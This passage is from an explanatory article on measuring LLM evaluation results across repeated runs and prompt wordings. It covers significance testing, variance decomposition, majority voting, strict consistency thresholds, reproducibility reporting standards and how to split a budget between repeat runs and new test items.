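The company should also report the number of messages on which accuracy rose and the number on which it fell, because the 28-point gain does not show that accuracy fell slightly on 40 messages.

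Repeated runs on the same message provide no new evidence about other messages. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of a model whose answers never change, so extra runs add no information. Suppose only the rich prompt is right on 12 messages and only the bare prompt is right on 5. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.14. If the company counts each result ten times, entering 120 and 50, the p-value falls below one in a million. To avoid this, the company can average the runs for each message before testing. It can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random messages from the results, each with all its runs, and recalculates the difference between the prompts.

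When Zhou and colleagues used careful intervals to rank 16 models on their programming problems, they couldn't reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models.

### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

So far the company has used one wording of each prompt. To test others, it writes several versions with the same content and runs each more than once. By the law of total variance, the variance of single-run scores equals the variance between the wordings' mean scores plus the average variance between runs of the same wording. Repeated runs let the company estimate the two separately.

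The average that the company observes for each wording still contains some noise from the runs, so it has to subtract that noise:

wording variance = variance of observed averages − (run variance / runs per wording).

The invented scores in the opening section, with three wordings and three runs of each, show how this works.

| | Bare prompt | Prompt with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the three observed averages | 49 | 1 |
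| Average variance between runs | 1 | 36 |
| Estimated wording variance | 49 − 1/3 = 48.7 | 1 − 36/3 = −11, reported as 0 |
| Wording standard deviation | 7.0 points | 0 |
| Run standard deviation | 1 point | 6 points |
| Standard deviation of one run with a random wording | 7.0 points | 6.0 points |

The totals in the last row are similar, but the two prompts need different remedies. With the bare prompt, the company can find the best wording and keep it. Rewording won't help with the other prompt, so the company has to make the success rates less uncertain or combine several answers.

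A negative variance estimate means that the averages happened to be closer together than run noise would usually leave them, since a true variance can't be negative. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only three wordings. The true spread across wordings could be anywhere from about 4 to 44 points for the bare prompt, and as high as 5 for the prompt with instructions. If the company can do 30 runs, it will learn much more about the effect of wording from ten wordings with three runs each than from three wordings with ten runs each.

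### A repeatability framework tested on medical questions

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for written diagnoses in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They call agreement between runs of the same prompt "repeatability" and agreement between different prompts "reproducibility". They tested three models, all now old, on 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. Each model answered every question and case 100 times with each of five reasoning prompts, giving 912,000 responses in total.

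To compare meanings, the researchers turned each response into a list of numbers called an embedding and measured how closely the embeddings of each pair of runs pointed in the same direction. For reproducibility, they averaged the embeddings over each prompt's 100 runs before comparing prompts. Averaging removes nearly all of the run-to-run variation, leaving the effect of the prompt.

A second pair of scores used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The entropy-based repeatability score doesn't really compare runs, because a model that splits its probability between two diagnoses in the same way every time gets the same score whether or not its final answers agree.

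On the exam questions, the researchers compared ChatGPT-4's repeatability scores with doctors' verdicts on its diagnoses. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses. For the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, correct diagnoses scored higher on the entropy measure. High agreement between runs was therefore a poor sign that a diagnosis was correct.

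The framework is useful when answers are free text. For a structured task, comparing the labels is simpler and stricter, because two long explanations can be very similar and still end in different labels.

### Choosing a measure to fit the use

If the company sorts 10,000 messages a day and cares only about how many reach the wrong team, average accuracy is the right measure. At that volume, the standard deviation of the rich prompt's daily accuracy is only 0.41 points, so a bad day is barely worse than an average one.

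If a single run of 100 messages will decide something, such as whether to renew a contract, the company should look at the low end of the scores. The worst score is easy to understand, but a low percentile is more useful because it can be compared between sets with different numbers of runs. If the scores are roughly normal, one run in twenty with the rich prompt will fall below 68 − 1.645 × 4.1 ≈ 61%.

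The all-k-correct rate suits cases where the same question comes up repeatedly and every answer has to be right. The value of *k* should match how often the question is asked, so if about five customers a week ask it, *k* = 5 gives the share of questions that the model would answer correctly for all five. That share is 33% of messages with the rich prompt and 40% with the bare prompt.

### When majority voting helps

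If the company can afford several requests per message, it can ask five times and keep the most common answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the tries are independent. The vote is right when at least three of the five answers are:

success rate of the vote = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68.

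| Success rate on a single try | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of five votes | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Voting raises accuracy on messages with a success rate above one half and lowers it on messages with a rate below one half. More votes strengthen both effects. With 101 votes, a success rate of 0.6 rises to about 0.98 and a rate of 0.4 falls to about 0.02. The answers become highly repeatable in both cases, so good agreement after a vote is weak evidence of accuracy.

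With more than two categories, voting can help even when the success rate is below one half. Suppose the model picks the right category 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time. If the company breaks ties at random, taking five votes raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.51, because the wrong votes are split among three categories. The 0.32 in the table applies when all the wrong answers agree.

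If we again assume that each message has only one plausible wrong answer, five votes with the rich prompt raise average accuracy only from 68% to 70% and reduce the standard deviation only from 4.1 to 3.9 points, because the chance of a correct answer on hard messages stays at 0.5. The all-10-correct rate rises more, from 24% to 40%, the same as with the bare prompt, because voting removes the occasional mistakes on easy messages. Voting takes five times as many model calls.

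Wang points out that averaging repeated scores doesn't change the expected accuracy, but voting does. The 70% is therefore the accuracy of a system that makes five requests per message, so the company shouldn't report it as the accuracy of a single answer.

### Accuracy under stricter thresholds

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a March 2025 Wharton paper by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, was an early demonstration of how much the choice of measure matters. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, then applied several thresholds for passing a question, from a majority of correct answers to all 100. The models did best at the majority threshold. When all 100 answers had to be correct, most prompts barely beat random guessing.

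A model that answers a quarter of four-option questions correctly 100 times in a row is clearly not guessing on those questions. Random guessing also averages 25%, but it would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row. Comparing the two percentages therefore understates the model's performance.

The researchers also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole test. These were the most extreme questions in the set, but with 100 independent tries per prompt, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 20 points.

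Current models make far fewer mistakes, but strict thresholds still lower their scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into families, each with an original question and three close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

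All five reached 100% on the lenient version of the family measure, which requires only one success in four, so their failures were mostly lapses on problems they could solve. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These gaps are probably larger than they would be on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues' selection rule favours questions with unstable results. They used an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The family measure also combines repeated tries with changes to the question, so it can't show which of the two causes a failure. With 136 families, a score near 86% has a margin of error of up to about 6 points either way for new families of the same kind.

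### Proposed reporting standards

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, checked 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated systems built from several language-model steps. Of these, 75% lacked controls for randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps. They propose a standard that lists the minimum material others need to repeat an evaluation.

Economists have a related problem because they often use a model's labels as data for further analysis. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for articles and their replication packages (the published data and code). They treat each output as a draw from a distribution, even at temperature 0. To show the consequences, they classified the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the labels affected regressions that used them.

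Labelling errors can make a result wrong even when it is repeatable. Suppose half of all filings are positive, and share prices rise 5 points more after a positive filing than after a negative one. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, 90% of the filings labelled positive really are positive, and so are 10% of those labelled negative. The measured difference is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = 4 points. Every new run with the same error rate will also give about 4 points, which is 1 point too low.

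Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found on three datasets that the choice of how to measure a concept can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. In a large sample, random errors like those in the filings example would shrink the coefficient but not reverse its sign, while errors related to the outcome can reverse it. The researchers also warn that a stable overall score can hide changes in a few influential labels. They recommend repeating the final analysis with each run's labels and reporting how much the results vary. They also correct for bias with a sample of expert labels.

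Under their guidelines, researchers report the exact model version, prompt, settings and date of access, and repeat their runs. They choose the number of runs based on the observed uncertainty, and a replication succeeds if it falls within margins set in advance. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) similarly proposes "ε-reproducibility" instead of identical output, because requiring exact repetition would mean giving up the best models and some large projects. Either approach is sensible if the margin is based on the measured spread across runs. An author who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough to accept any replication.

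The terms can be confusing because researchers use them differently. Shyr and colleagues use "reproducibility" for agreement across prompts, while Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use it for similar findings on new data and call agreement across prompts or models "robustness". Researchers should therefore state what changed between the runs and what stayed fixed.

### Whether repeated runs cost too much

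Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, but for short structured tasks the total is often small. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* describes 30 runs of each of eight prompt configurations on GPT-3.5, which cost about $36 in total, or 15 cents per run. Reasoning models cost more, and an agent that works for hours on each task can make even a second run expensive.

The objection is stronger when the money could pay for more test items instead. Let *σ*² be the variance of success rates between items and *μ* the average *p*(1 − *p*). With *N* items and *R* runs, the variance of the average, as an estimate for new items, is

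(*σ*² + *μ*/*R*)/*N*.

More runs reduce only the second term. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance, 1 + *μ*/*σ*². Its median was 1.34 on their programming problems, so even unlimited runs would have narrowed a typical model's interval by only 14%. They recommend doing a pilot of two or three runs, mainly to measure the two variances, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

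The helpdesk prompts show how much this advice depends on the prompt. For the bare prompt, *μ* is 0 and the ceiling is 1, so repeat runs can't improve the estimate. For the rich prompt, *μ* is 0.169 and *σ*² is 0.049, which puts the ceiling at about 4.5, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by more than half.

The best number of runs also depends on the cost of a new item. If *c* is the cost of one labelled message divided by the cost of one model answer, √(*cμ*/*σ*²) runs give the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. If labelling a message by hand costs as much as 20 model answers, the company should make about eight runs with the rich prompt. If its ratio of variances were the same as in the programming test, it should make only two.

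Repeats usually help more when the aim is to compare two prompts. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, because many of the same questions are hard for both models. This overlap should be even greater for two prompts given to the same model, unless one of them changes which questions are hard.

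Large tests don't need many full runs to estimate an average. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that in late 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times but ran MMLU-Pro, with over 12,000 questions, only once. That is a reasonable use of a budget, but a single run can't show how stable individual answers are. A second pass over 500 randomly chosen questions would add about 4% to the cost. If the result changed on 10% of them, the standard error of that figure would be only 1.3 percentage points.
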